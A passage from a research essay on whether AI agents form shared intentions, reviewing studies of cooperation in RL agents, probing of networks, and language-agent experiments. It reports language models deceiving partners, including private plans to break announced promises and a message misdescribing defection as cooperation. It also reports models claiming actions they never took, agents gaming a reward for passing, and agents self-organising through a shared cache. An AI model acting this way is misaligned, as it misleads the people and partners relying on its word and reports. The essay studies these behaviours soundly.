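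Reward was a poor measure of interdependence when cooperation was optional. COLE and HSP both scored 120 when playing with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, but COLE averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and HSP only 1.82. In the human teams, the correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.19 where cooperation was optional and 0.81 where it was required. On a linear fit, reward therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in constructive interdependence in the first case and 66% in the second.

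The higher correlation in the kitchen that requires cooperation doesn't show that a high reward indicates shared intention, because the measure there largely counts soups, as the reward does. One player has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots, so three onions and a dish must cross the counter for each soup. The best human-MEP team scored 120, or six soups at 20 points each, and had 24 constructive interdependencies, which is four per soup. The best teams with COLE and FCP also had four per soup.

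The measure improves on the record-based measures in one respect, because it counts only contributions that reach the goal. But it still describes what the players did, not why they did it. An agent that put onions on the counter at fixed times, whatever its partner was doing, would earn full credit each time the partner used one. The scripted partner behaves much like this. When the tester controls the offers, the measure gives some evidence that the receiver is responsive, but it gives no evidence that the giver responds to anyone.

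### Rewarding the measure

Biswas and colleagues also tried training FCP, MEP and HSP to cooperate by adding constructive interdependence to their reward:

r_modified = r_task + α · r_teaming, with α = 0.3.

Constructive interdependence rose steadily over 5 million time steps, but hardly changed in agents trained on the task reward alone. Both groups performed the task about equally well. These preliminary results suggest that the original agents could have learned to pass things to each other but had too little incentive to do so.

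The new reward for passing onions makes the measure weaker evidence of cooperation. When only soup earns a reward, an agent that takes an onion from its partner may be responding to the partner's plan. If passing is also rewarded, the agent gains from an unnecessary pass whenever the bonus is worth more than the soup reward lost through the delay. Excluding loops prevents the agents from earning credit by passing one onion back and forth, but they could still pass every onion across the counter when carrying some would be quicker.

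A tester who wants to know whether such agents cooperate should therefore test for behavior that their training didn't reward. One option is to stop the partner and see whether the agent keeps filling the counter with onions that nobody collects. Another is to give the partner plenty of onions but no clean dish. An agent that has only learned to pass onions would keep passing them, while one that was trying to serve the soup together with its partner would bring a dish.

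## Evidence from inside the network

An agent that brings a dish when onions pile up on the counter may be tracking what its partner is trying to do, or it may simply be reacting to the full counter. Researchers with access to the agent's network can look for the difference in its internal activity, a long list of numbers that changes at every step of the game.

### Reading a network and changing it

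Researchers usually begin with a *linear probe*, a simple model that they train to read a chosen piece of information from this activity. They record the activity g at many moments of play and label each moment with the fact they are interested in, such as whether the partner is heading for the onions, the dishes or the pot. For each possible answer k, the probe learns a list of weights wₖ and calculates a score:

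lₖ = wₖ · g

For each possible answer, the probe multiplies each number in g by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It predicts the answer with the highest score, and the researchers test its predictions on games it wasn't trained on. A probe this simple can't compute much, so if it predicts well, the network has probably already made the information explicit. A second probe, trained on the agent's raw observations, shows how much of that information could be read without the network.

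Networks can carry information they don't use. Suppose a tiny network has an internal number g₁ that shows whether the pot is full and another, g₂, that shows where the partner is going. A probe can read the partner's destination perfectly from g₂, but if the network's score for fetching a dish is 3g₁ + 0g₂, changing g₂ will never change whether the agent fetches a dish.

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. They can add a direction that a probe has learned, delete individual units, or copy in activity from another game. They can also erase a direction d of length 1 from the activity h, leaving everything else in place:

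h′ = h − (h · d)d

A large enough change to a network will disrupt almost anything, so researchers compare the result with a random change of the same size.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studies pairs of language models that exchanged messages before each round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In two of the models, Lorè and colleagues found a direction that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones. They erased this direction while the models were choosing actions. Because changing one player's action also changes what the other does next, they let play continue instead of examining single decisions. The models switched between actions more often, so their play depended on the direction, but this doesn't show that the direction represented what the other player intended.

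Failed interventions are harder to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could predict fairly well from a model's internal activity how strongly it favoured one action over the others. Yet steering that activity towards a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than random steering. Replacing the whole stretch of activity with activity from another case worked in 20.8%. The paper warns that the weak results don't prove the activity irrelevant. Arghal and colleagues found something similar in a language model that moves across a grid. They copied in activity from a version of the grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this at one layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, but doing it at every layer always did. A network may store the same information in several places, so changing one of them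 may have no effect.

### Probes that read teammates

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. The agents earned more reward when each landmark had an agent near it and when they avoided collisions. Each agent could see where the landmarks and its teammates were, but had no memory. After training, the researchers recorded 4,000 games of 25 steps each and trained probes to predict, from the activity inside one agent's network, which landmark each teammate would end up covering.

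The usual training method, MADDPG, made agents' destinations too easy to predict. In one run, an agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful games, so a probe could be almost perfectly accurate by always giving the same answer. Matiisen and colleagues therefore probed agents trained with a modified method that shuffled the order of teammates in each agent's observations. These agents couldn't learn, for example, that the teammate listed first always goes to landmark 2.

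With these shuffled agents, probes of the network's first hidden layer predicted teammates' destinations with 50 to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. Probes of the raw observations were less accurate, so the network had made the information more explicit. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to model one another's intentions.

A simpler forecast, based on where the agents start, could explain much of this result. The probes already beat chance at the first step, before any agent had done anything that could reveal its aim. At that point the network had little information beyond the agents' positions, and an agent that starts near a landmark often ends up there. Matiisen and colleagues also didn't change the network's internal activity, so their probes can't show whether the agents used the information the probes decoded.

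The same paper reports a test with unfamiliar partners. Matiisen and colleagues paired one trained agent with two "Sheldon" agents, each of which always went straight to its own fixed landmark. This left one landmark for the trained agent to cover. The table gives results for three agents from one run of the standard method, and other runs showed a similar pattern:

| Agent | How often it covered its favourite landmark in successful games with its training partners | Team success when only its favourite was free | How often it covered its least favoured landmark in those games | Team success when only its least favoured was free |
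|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 65% | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 99% | 78% | 0% | 2% |

These agents covered all three landmarks in 48% of games with their training partners. They did better when the fixed partners left an agent's favourite landmark free, and almost always failed when only its least favourite was free. The agents had mostly divided up the landmarks during training, although agents 1 and 2 swapped favourites in about a quarter of successful games.

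The probe results come from shuffled agents and these failures come from standard ones, so together they don't show that one network encoded where its teammates were going and failed to use it. The shuffled agents did about as well with fixed partners as with their training partners. They may have used their forecasts of where the partners were going, or just headed for whichever landmark nobody else was near. Even an agent that always succeeded here wouldn't need interlocking intentions, because a partner that goes to its own spot whatever happens can be treated as a moving obstacle.

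Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, gave agents more reason to keep track of their partners. Their agents had memory and played Overcooked with partners who differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. Each agent could decide which job its partner did. Probes could read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, and became more accurate as the game went on. When Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through with one who had the opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the jobs and soup production recovered.

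The probes worked best on agents that had trained with many partners and could assign the jobs, and much less well on agents that had trained with many partners but couldn't assign them. More surprisingly, the results for agents that had trained with only one partner fell in between, although their training gave them no reason to tell partners apart. A slow partner changes how quickly onions and soups move through the kitchen, so information about its speed may have entered the agents' memory as a by-product.

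Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't intervene on the agents' memory either, though they suggest copying it from one game to another in future work. Their probes decoded how fast a partner was, not what it was trying to do. Because the partner couldn't choose its job, the experiment couldn't show whether the agent would work through a partner's own aim.

### A plan inside one agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes and then interventions to study an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets without getting them stuck. The agent had no built-in model of how the game works and no built-in procedure for searching through possible moves. Bush and colleagues counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted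 on them.

The agent's internal activity forms a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Both did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

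The routes also changed in ways that suggest planning. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, its predicted route became more accurate, as we would expect if it was using the time to plan.

For the interventions, they built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along one. It normally chose the short route. Bush and colleagues added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. The table shows how often this made the agent solve the level the long way:

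| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random directions varied widely, but the probe directions worked more often at every layer. The agent therefore uses the information it carries about its future moves to choose those moves.

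This meets part of Bratman's description of a planning agent, because the agent works out steps towards an end, fills in missing ones and acts on the result. The evidence that its plans persist is weaker. Bush and colleagues added the "never" direction again at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that a changed plan would last without repeated intervention. The evidence that a plan rules out conflicting options is also limited, because each probe gives only one output per square and can't show two rival routes through the same square.

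A tester could check whether the agent's internal plan persists by using a level with two equally short routes. They would push the plan towards one route, stop intervening, and see whether the agent keeps to that route, as it should if the plan works like an intention. Sokoban is a single-player game, so the test would still involve only one agent.

### Interventions on what agents represent about each other

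Few researchers have carried out such interventions on agents that work together. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) describe interpretability research in this field as "anecdotal" and propose using steering and patching.

The closest study is *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). They trained two agents on a task they had also given to mice. Each agent had to reach a "nose-poke" location on its own side of a barrier, and both could earn a reward only if they poked within two time steps of each other. The locations moved between trials, so the agents couldn't rely on timing alone. Each agent learned to wait when its partner was still far away.

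Jiang and colleagues found units in the networks that they called "hold" units, which were more active when an agent was near its location but its partner wasn't. "Proceed" units were more active when both agents were close. Deleting the proceed units reduced pokes by 73%. Deleting the hold units hardly changed the number of pokes, but more pokes failed because the partner wasn't ready. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

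This is good evidence that the agents used information about their partners, because each deletion caused the kind of failure one would predict. But the units track where the two agents are, so an agent could rely on them without representing whether its partner is coming to poke or just passing by.

An agent can also depend on information about another agent while working against it. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) trained an "explorer" to visit new parts of a grid and a "chaser" to block it by colliding with it. When they removed the ten patterns of activity in the chaser's network that were most closely linked to activity in the explorer's, the chaser collided with the explorer less often and lost sight of it more often. Removing a similar amount of random activity had no such effect. The chaser needed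 to track the explorer in order to block it, just as Bratman's soldiers need to watch each other as they fight to the death.

Other researchers build agents whose information about teammates is easier to change. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses policies that base their decisions on concepts people can understand and alter. Altering these concepts can reveal what a team's coordination depends on. In *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), agents finding their way through a maze send each other codes for their intended moves, and the researchers remove, freeze or shuffle these codes. These interventions can show that agents rely on the information, but the designers decided in advance to include it.

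*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) looks for groups of agents by measuring the mutual information between their internal states, without changing what any agent represents about another. A common cause could produce this mutual information, as it could with mutual information between actions. Apparently nobody has yet changed a representation of a teammate's intention that an agent developed for itself and checked whether the agent then treats the teammate differently.

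### Forecasting a partner and intending with one

Even that experiment wouldn't be enough if the agent used its partner's intention only to predict the partner's moves. Ann, for example, could use Ben's intention to travel to Boston just to predict that he will be at the airport at nine. If their intentions interlock, she also has a reason to keep him willing to go.

The two agents in a kitchen could differ in the same way. An agent that forecasts its partner uses the partner's aim to predict where the onions will be. If another way of getting the onions there is just as quick and reliable, it no longer matters to this agent whether the partner still has that aim. It still matters to an agent with an interlocking intention, because the partner's aim is part of how that agent intends the soup to get served. To tell the two apart, a tester needs a situation in which the partner's aim makes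 no difference to what the partner will do.

### An experiment with a bell and a gate

Suppose an agent needs an onion that is on the other side of the kitchen. Sometimes a cook carries it over, and sometimes a motorised cart does. The tester programs both. The cook has an aim and does whatever serves it, such as fetching a dish when the soup is ready, while the cart only follows fixed rules. The agent therefore does better in training if it learns which of them it is working with.

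The tester has to make sure that this difference shows up in play. *Before We Act* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects together, points out that two teammates can behave identically in every recorded situation and still respond in opposite ways to a new action. It separates a teammate's adaptation from an action's direct effects by comparing two versions of the same situation. In one the teammate reacts, and in the other it replays recorded moves:

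R = A − D

Here A is the advantage of the new action over the usual one when the teammate reacts, D is the advantage when the teammate replays its moves, and R is the part of A that comes from the teammate's adaptation. The tester can use R to find training situations in which the cook adapts and the cart doesn't.

In the test, the cook or the cart has stopped at a fork in the path while carrying the onion. The agent can ring a bell or swing a gate. If the cook is carrying the onion, the bell signals that the soup is still on order, so the cook carries on to the pot. If the cart is carrying it, the bell switches on the cart's motor. The gate pushes either carrier to the pot, whatever it would otherwise have done. The tester keeps the onion's path, arrival time and reward the same in every case.

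An agent that only forecasts has no reason to treat the cook and the cart differently. It might ring the bell out of habit, but it would do so for both. An agent with an interlocking intention has a reason to ring the bell for the cook, because the gate would bypass the cook's aim, but no such reason for the cart.

The tester then looks inside the network. One probe learns to distinguish the cook from the cart at the fork, and the difference between its two sets of weights gives a direction v. Another learns to predict where the onion will go next, which gives a direction f of length 1. Removing the part of v that lies along f leaves

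v′ = v − (v · f)f.

Adding v′ to the network's activity should make it register a cook where there is really a cart, without changing what the second probe reads. The tester would remove any other directions that carry forecasts in the same way, and check that the forecasts stay the same in later layers. The two kinds of agent should respond differently:

| What the tester does | Agent that only forecasts | Agent with an interlocking intention |
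|---|---|---|
| Leaves the network alone | Makes the same choice for cook and cart | Prefers the bell for the cook, but not for the cart |
| Makes the network register the cart as a cook | Doesn't change its choice | Starts to prefer the bell |
| Makes the network register the cook as a cart | Doesn't change its choice | Stops preferring the bell |
| Changes the forecast of where the onion will go | Changes its own route | Changes its own route |
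| Makes a random change of the same size | Changes little or nothing | Changes little or nothing |

Changing the forecast is a check on the method. If even that has no effect, the tester hasn't found a part of the network that controls behaviour, and the other results mean little.

An agent could also prefer the bell because it leads to more reward. If cooks in training stop helping once a gate has swept them along, an agent trained on reward will learn to avoid the gate. The tester can reduce this problem by putting the fork at the very end of the game, when offending the cook can no longer lower the agent's reward, though a habit of avoiding the gate might persist. Offering unfamiliar choices, such as pointing at the pot or snatching the onion, would also help, because an interlocking intention should carry over to them and a narrow habit wouldn't.

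The agent may instead have a general rule against pushing cooks around. The tester can check this by having the cook block the way with a mop that has nothing to do with the soup. An agent that avoids the gate just as strongly in this case is probably following such a rule, whereas one that avoids it only when the two are making soup is responding to the cook's part in making it.

Agents trained only on a shared reward may well fail this test, since their reward is the same whether they use the bell or the gate. Failing wouldn't rule out cooperation, and passing would support interlocking intentions only for the agent being tested. If both agents were trained, the tester would have to run the experiment on each of them. The tester also couldn't look up either agent's aim in its program, so they would first have to establish that each agent has one, using interventions like those of Bush and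 colleagues.

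## Plans and promises among language-model agents

Testers cannot look up a trained agent's aim in its program, but a language agent can state its aim in words. It can also announce a plan, accept a task, agree on who does what and report that something has gone wrong, and a tester can then compare its words with its actions. This makes it possible to test two of the conditions directly, the meshing of partners' sub-plans and Cohen and Levesque's duty to inform.

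### What a stated intention is worth

If Ann tells Ben that she will buy the tickets, he has good reason to think that she intends to. People usually know what they intend, and Ann can expect trouble if she turns up without tickets. A language model has learned from text full of such sentences, so it can produce the same one even if nothing inside it will lead it to buy tickets. The sentence is still evidence of an intention if agents that write it usually do what it describes, but how often they do so varies widely.

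Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three leading models play six games in groups, over ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, then acted. The same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of the agents that broke their word had written in their private plans that they would. A tester who can read the private plans therefore has much better evidence than a partner who sees only the announcements. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which led to unequal payoffs from the first round to the last.

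*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that leading models in one-round games broke public promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so. The paper compares this to pursuing payoffs without reflection rather than to deliberate deception. On that reading, the promise played no part in the later choice, whereas an intention to keep it would have counted against breaking it.

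An agent can also misdescribe what it is offering. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines messages between models that could cooperate or defect. In one exchange, Gemini said it would cooperate in the next round, and both players did. In another, Claude proposed that both cooperate and then defected while its partner cooperated. In a third, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, so its message would have misled anyone who didn't check it against the rules.

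An agent that doesn't follow a plan may still have understood it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models can describe how players should take turns in a coordination game and then fail to take turns themselves. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports that information about a task is often clearer in a model's internal states than in its behaviour. Failing to carry out a plan therefore doesn't show that the agent was insincere when it wrote the plan.

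### Promises an agent can't keep

Searle pointed out that a promise presupposes that the speaker can do what they promise. A chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it can't remind anyone to do something tomorrow. *Empty Commitments* tested how often models make promises they can't keep, using 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." The model had no tools in the simplest setup and basic tools, such as a calculator, in the second. Three more setups each added one tool to the basic set, either a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass tasks to human staff.

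When four small open models had no tools and no information about how they ran, they made promises they couldn't keep in 37.2% of their replies and reported doing things they hadn't done in another 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. Most of their other replies openly declined the request. An automatic judge labelled the replies, and human annotators found that it labelled them as empty promises too readily. Even if every such disagreement counts as a false alarm, the failure rate is at least 31.5%.

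Some of these promises came from ignorance. When the researchers told the models that they couldn't act between messages, the failure rate without tools fell to 25.0%. People also promise in good faith to do things they later find they can't do, so a promise made in ignorance is only weak evidence against an intention. The remaining failures are harder to excuse, because a planner who intends to send a reminder has to take into account that it can't send one.

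When the models had a scheduler, they could keep a promise only by using it before the reply ended. They failed to use it for 7.6% of the relevant promises, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail. These failures violate Bratman's norm of means-end coherence. Telling the models how they ran didn't reduce these failures. A stricter instruction to use the scheduler or decline reduced failures overall by 4.4 percentage points, but it didn't reduce this kind. It also made the models refuse requests they could have met 8.8 percentage points more often.

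OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did much better. It failed in 4.4% of replies when it had no tools or information, and when it had a scheduler, it didn't make the necessary call for 1.2% of its promises. In 5,860 replies, it never claimed an action it hadn't taken, though it judged those replies itself.

These promises were to users, but an agent could also promise to tell a teammate when the soup is ready. If no message comes, a tester should first check whether the agent was still running when the soup was done. If it wasn't, the tester can't tell from its silence whether it was still committed.

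### Agreements that don't reach the decision

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested whether agents keep to plans that mesh. Two agents buy materials such as wood and stone from a common supply, each for projects the other can't see. They exchange up to five messages each and then buy at the same time. If their combined order for any material exceeds the supply, neither earns any reward. For example, if there are ten units of stone and they agree to take six and four, both get nothing if the first orders six but the second orders five.

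The researchers used only problems that every model could solve alone when it had all the information. They ran 720 games of four rounds with pairs drawn from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Where the agents' projects conflicted most, talking raised the pairs' earnings from 18.0% to 63.2% of the best possible joint reward. Even so, pairs ordered too much in 15.7% of all rounds. An automatic judge, which agreed moderately well with human readers, found that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds where the pair ordered too much.

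The agents' private notes suggest two explanations. Sometimes an agent that had proposed a split worked out its order from scratch without referring to the proposal. This violates Bratman's stability norm, because the agent had learned nothing that gave it a reason to reconsider. At other times, an agent noticed an order that would earn it more and switched to it. This might be ordinary self-interest, since each agent earned its own reward. In both cases, the partner found out only after both agents had bought.

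Yao and colleagues showed one pairing of models the full details of both agents' projects before they talked, but the agents abandoned agreements almost as often. Orders that exceeded the supply fell from 12.3% to 8.1% of rounds, while abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. Agents that intended their plans to mesh would have had a reason to check their orders against the agreement, but these agents often didn't check.

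Coding agents have similar trouble. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each add a feature to the same software. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 25% of tasks, around 50% below a single agent that wrote both features. The agents broke explicit promises, ignored agreements about where their code should join, and overwrote each other's changes, expecting the two versions to merge cleanly.

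### When the goal changes

Plans that mesh may later need to change, and then someone has to tell the other agents. Kim, Agichtein and colleagues (2026), in *When the Plan Changes*, describe two agents repairing a water network when new orders arrive to deliver bottled water instead. One agent receives the orders, replies "Understood," and continues the repair. The other also continues, but it is offline. Both do the same obsolete work, but only the first knew about the new orders and failed to act on them or pass them on.

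To distinguish such cases, Kim and colleagues built a simulation with three agents. Each has a repair task, a delivery task and an obligation that holds whatever the goal. When the goal changes, the simulation records separately whether an agent receives the notice, acknowledges it, adopts the new goal, passes the notice on and does the new work. Old assignments remain when an agent adopts the new goal, so its teammates may keep working on the old one. If an agent leaves, its unfinished tasks stay assigned to it until another agent claims them.

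Most of the results come from scripted agents that Kim and colleagues designed to fail in known ways. Across 36 variations, which included lost connections, false orders and departing teammates, a script that acknowledged, adopted and passed on genuine orders finished everything on time in 24. A script that only acknowledged the orders and one that adopted them without telling the others each did so in 12. A more efficient script, which told everyone first, finished in 35, so the tasks were feasible.

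A small language model, Qwen3 4B, did worse. In three runs with a changed goal, the agent that received notice of the change never adopted it, and the news never reached the other two agents. The model could acknowledge, adopt or pass on a notice correctly when told to do only that step. When asked to do all three in order, it instead acknowledged the notice three times. But it also failed to finish any of three runs in which nothing changed, so its failures don't show a particular difficulty with revising shared plans.

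In a further experiment, the model worked with two scripted teammates and had software that listed its tasks and removed pointless options. With this software alone, it completed one of four test cases. Kim and colleagues then added a rule that made the model put off its own work until it had sent the new goal to both teammates, and it completed all four. With a general reminder to coordinate instead, it completed none. In one case, the model sent its first message sooner without the rule, but one teammate never got the news. The results support the practical value of a duty to inform, but the software imposed that duty, so they give no evidence that the model itself had a goal of making the change mutually believed.

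The way a system passes messages can also hide failures. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied search systems in which one agent hands work to another and sees only the final response. When a website refused access to a page, agents working alone answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% when they had to delegate and 52% when they could choose whether to delegate. The paper suggests hidden errors may explain part of this gap. The second agent could have mentioned the blocked page in its response, so a tester should check both what the agent can report and what it does report.

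### Puzzles with divided information

Informing a partner matters most when neither has all the information. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, gave pairs of agents four puzzles of this kind, with 30 turns to solve each one. They used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the scores say little about current models. They then repeated the puzzles with instructions such as changing strategy after two failures and confirming that both partners understood each other:

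| Puzzle | Solved, original prompt | Solved, extra instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent describes four abstract shapes, and the other puts them in order | 34% | 46% |
| One sees a map, and the other moves without seeing it | 55% | 68% |
| Both fill in a grid, but one can place only crosses and the other only circles | 73% | 80% |
| Each sees a scene with different objects missing, and they find all four differences | 80% | 88% |
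| Average | 60.5% | 70.5% |

Failure to use feedback was the clearest sign of trouble. It appeared in 78.5% of the 400 original conversations that failed and 21.5% of those that succeeded, though GPT-4o also identified the errors. One pair submitted an order of shapes, learned that two were wrong, tried another order and then went back to the first. Another pair blamed the checking tool when it reported that their grid still differed from the target.

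These pairs sometimes fell short of mutual responsiveness, because their adjustments didn't help solve the puzzle, but they may still have been trying to solve it together. About 12% of the errors came from misreading the picture or its layout, and a committed partner with poor eyesight could make the same mistakes. The agents also did better with extra instructions, which suggests that they could sometimes use feedback but didn't unless told to.

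### Good agents in poor teams

An agent may be good at a task and still be a poor teammate. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, measured the two separately in ALEM, a simulated survival world where agents explore, build and fight. Some tasks need several agents to act at the same moment, and others need one to finish what another has started. Each team had three agents with different specialities. The table gives part of the results for the hardest setting, as percentages of the highest possible reward:

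| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 did twice as well as the much smaller Gemma model on ordinary tasks but less than half as well on coordination. Across all difficulties, it traded with its teammates more than any other model did, at 48.9 trades per evaluation against Gemini's 29.3, but it revived fallen teammates about half as often. A tester who counted only trades would therefore have judged it the more cooperative model.

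Tessera and colleagues also stopped the agents from sending messages. Gemini's coordination score dropped from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its score on ordinary tasks dropped only from 13.8% to 11.6%. The messages were therefore changing what teammates did, which Lowe and colleagues call positive listening. About 39% of Gemini's messages proposed a joint target, 41% assigned a teammate a task and 36% concerned timing. Nearly 18% of its private notes included a contingency plan. Together, the messages and notes did much of what Bratman says a shared intention does.

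A self-interested agent might also do this work, because arranging a joint action can raise the organiser's own score. By default, the game rewards agents individually and gives a coordination bonus only to those who take part. These models also played with copies of themselves. All six teams that combined different models coordinated worse than the same models did with their copies, by 3.3 percentage points on average.

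### Using the work of an unknown partner

Unlike the agents in ALEM, the two agents who needed each other's results in the arithmetic experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues did not know that they had teammates. The researchers give a step-by-step record of one run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Every agent could list the notes in a shared store, read one, write one or submit an answer. All began by listing the notes and found none. The first agent of the pair calculated its half and saved it as C_B, the name its task used. The second saved the other half as C_A. Both then listed the notes again, read the one they lacked, and submitted the right answer.

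The two other agents had self-contained problems, and in this run both happened to save their answers under the same name. One read the other's answer, 77, decided it was wrong for its own problem, and correctly submitted 52. Abrahamsson and colleagues count this as access to another agent's work, although it helped none of the agents.

The prompt told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting." GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's notes in 50 of 50 runs with that instruction and in 1 of 50 without it. A second version of the experiment, which another researcher built from a written description, produced the same figures. The effect came largely from timing. Every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and partners usually saved their first notes one step later. With the instruction, 99 of 100 agents in the first version and 97 of 100 in the second looked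 again after their partner had written. Without it, none did. Agents also wrote less without the instruction. At least one of the pair saved a note in all 50 runs with it in each version, but in only 28 runs of the first version and 23 of the second without it.

Other models behaved very differently. In the original version, Claude Sonnet 5's agents read each other's notes in 2 of 50 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in none, mainly because they rarely wrote any. The agents could use stored notes, though. When the researchers put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, Claude Sonnet 5 and the three other models tested nearly always found them and got the right answer. The wording of the prompts also mattered. When the second researcher wrote new prompts, GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's notes in 41 of 50 runs, but both gave the right answer in only 13.

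The agents depended on each other, since joint success disappeared when each had a private store. But there is little sign that they wrote notes for each other's benefit. GPT-6 Astra saved notes in 50 of 50 runs whether the store was shared or private. This is weak evidence on its own, because the prompts were identical and an agent that wrongly assumed it had a partner would have written just as often. The agents' recorded reasoning adds to the evidence. Of the 381 agents that needed a partner's result and read another agent's note, only 21 mentioned any other party in their reasoning, and none of GPT-6 Astra's 100 did.

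Let J be that both agents submit the right answer. Bratman's first condition requires each agent to intend that they both do so, but each agent's task was only to report its own answer, and nothing it did suggests that it cared whether anyone else finished. For their intentions to interlock, each would have to rely on the other's intention, but these agents treated the missing half as a value to look up. Their plans did mesh, but largely because the task had given both agents the same names for the two halves. This is a common cause, like the lever-pullers' joint training.

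The pair comes closer to mutual responsiveness, since each agent's answer depended on what the other had written. But each responded to a number because its own answer required it, much as a navigator might use a depth that a stranger marked on a chart. There is also no evidence of persistence interdependence. In the original version, GPT-6 Astra's agents searched more when the store was private and the missing number never came, with 6.2 operations each instead of 5.0. They kept working on their own task, with no sign that this depended on anyone else's commitment.

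Common knowledge is also missing. In some runs, the researchers filled the store beforehand. Their notes, like a partner's, carried no author's name, so an agent that read a note it hadn't written couldn't tell whether it came from a partner or from the researchers. On Halpern and Moses's definition, if those runs count as possible, the agent didn't know that it had a partner, let alone what the partner intended.

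Agents in OpenAI's test environments also organised themselves through a shared cache in a July 2026 incident, which the evaluation group METR (2026) investigated.

### Conditions met, failed and untested

The table gives the position for language agents that do know about their partners:

| Condition | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they J | Partly supported | Some agents propose joint targets and plan for setbacks, but their own rewards could explain this |
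| Interlocking intentions | Untested | None of these experiments let an agent choose between working through its partner's aim and bypassing it |
| Meshing sub-plans | Met at times, often failed | Agents can agree on plans that fit, then act on different ones |
| Mutual responsiveness | Partly met | Messages change what partners do, but agents often ignore feedback or adjust in unhelpful ways |
| Persistence interdependence | Untested | None of these experiments compared a partner that gives up for good with one that pauses |
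| Common knowledge | Untested | Agents exchange information, but nobody checked whether their choices depend on its being open to both |
| Duty to inform | Failed in one small model | The model passed on a changed goal reliably only when software made it do so |

The failures mostly involve small or older models, and GPT-6.1 Sol's record on empty promises suggests that newer ones may do better. The untested conditions need new experiments, whatever the model. Song, Hu and colleagues (*Who Knows Who Knows?*, 2026) note that researchers know much less about how groups of agents form common knowledge than about how one agent infers another's beliefs. They propose a game in which agents must align their beliefs through conversation to coordinate over a key and a door.

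A tester could adapt the buying game in a similar way. Before the agents order, both learn that the supply of stone has halved. In one version they read the news in a shared channel, and in the other each reads it privately, without knowing whether its partner has read it too. Agents that track what is common knowledge between them should settle on smaller orders at once in the first version and check with each other before ordering in the second.

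## Agents built to share a goal or plan

Telling two agents separately that the supply of stone has halved shows how they respond to that news, but not how they would respond to other news. A designer can try to solve this problem by programming the conditions for acting together into the agents. If a program makes an agent tell its partners whenever it finds that their goal is impossible, researchers don't have to infer from a sample of its behaviour that it will do so.

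### Joint intentions as written rules

Nicholas Jennings built one of the earliest systems of this kind in the mid-1990s, to manage electricity transport. As Tambe describes it, the agents were jointly committed both to a goal and to a common recipe for reaching it. The common recipe guards against a problem that worried Jennings, that partners' solutions might cancel each other out. An agent that detected a need for joint action became the organiser, and had to form a team and secure its members' commitment. The teams seem to have had about three members.

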